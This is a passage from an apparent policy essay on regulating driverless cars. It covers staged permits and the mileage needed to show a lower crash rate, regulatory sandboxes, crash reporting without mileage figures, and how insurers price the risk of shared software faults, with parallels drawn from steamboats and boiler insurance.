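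Under staged permits, it is hard to decide when a company should move to the next stage. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on similar roads. If a fleet drives about 800,000 miles without one, regulators can be 95% confident that its injury crash rate is lower, and 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in a little over five months. If the fleet drives the same distance without a death, regulators can conclude only that its death rate is less than about 340 times the human rate. They can therefore use staged permits to catch a system that often causes injuries before it is widely used, but not to establish that a system rarely causes deaths.

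### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, at limited scale and for a limited time. The regulator may relax some rules or help the company work out how to meet them. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016, and the EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines under the act but still have to pay for any damage they cause.

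There is little evidence that sandboxes make products safer. The best-known results come from finance and concern how much investment the participating companies attracted. A carmaker also can't undo a collision the way a bank can refund a customer who loses money in a trial. For a person detector, a sandbox makes most sense in a fenced port or a warehouse where the workers know about the trial.

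Sandboxes may be more useful for learning how to assess a product, as the FAA and Collins did with their cruise-altitude adviser.

### Crash reports without mileage

The crash reports that NHTSA requires cost far less than approving each vehicle in advance, and they let the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety check Waymo's claims independently. But the institute could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo publishes its mileage.

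A company with ten reported crashes might have an excellent or a terrible safety record, depending on whether its vehicles drove ten million miles or 100,000. Steamboat historians had the same problem. Newspapers and officials recorded the explosions, but nobody had good estimates of how far passengers had travelled until the 1970s, so nobody could tell that the boats had become safer over several decades.

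Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) add that there is no standard definition of safety for automated vehicles. Regulators could fix part of this without waiting for a standard by requiring every operator to report its near misses and the miles it drives on each type of road.

### What insurers can and cannot price

Insurance partly made up for the lack of boiler standards. In 1866, almost 50 years before the ASME code, a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began to combine boiler insurance with regular inspections. Because the company paid when a boiler exploded, it had a stronger financial reason to find cracks than an inspector who received a $5 fee regardless of the result.

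California requires companies that test or operate driverless cars to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent funds, so there is money to compensate victims of an ordinary crash even if the company itself couldn't pay. Insurers also see claims for dents and minor injuries long before anyone can measure a death rate, so a rising premium can be an early warning.

Insurers are less able to price failures that have never happened, and driverless cars can also share the same fault. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, so the total cost for 100,000 of them is fairly predictable. If one faulty update makes 100,000 cars fail to detect people in the same conditions, the claims arrive together. An insurer would then need to examine the software and the maker's update procedure before setting a price, but like any other assessor, it would lack criteria for judging them.
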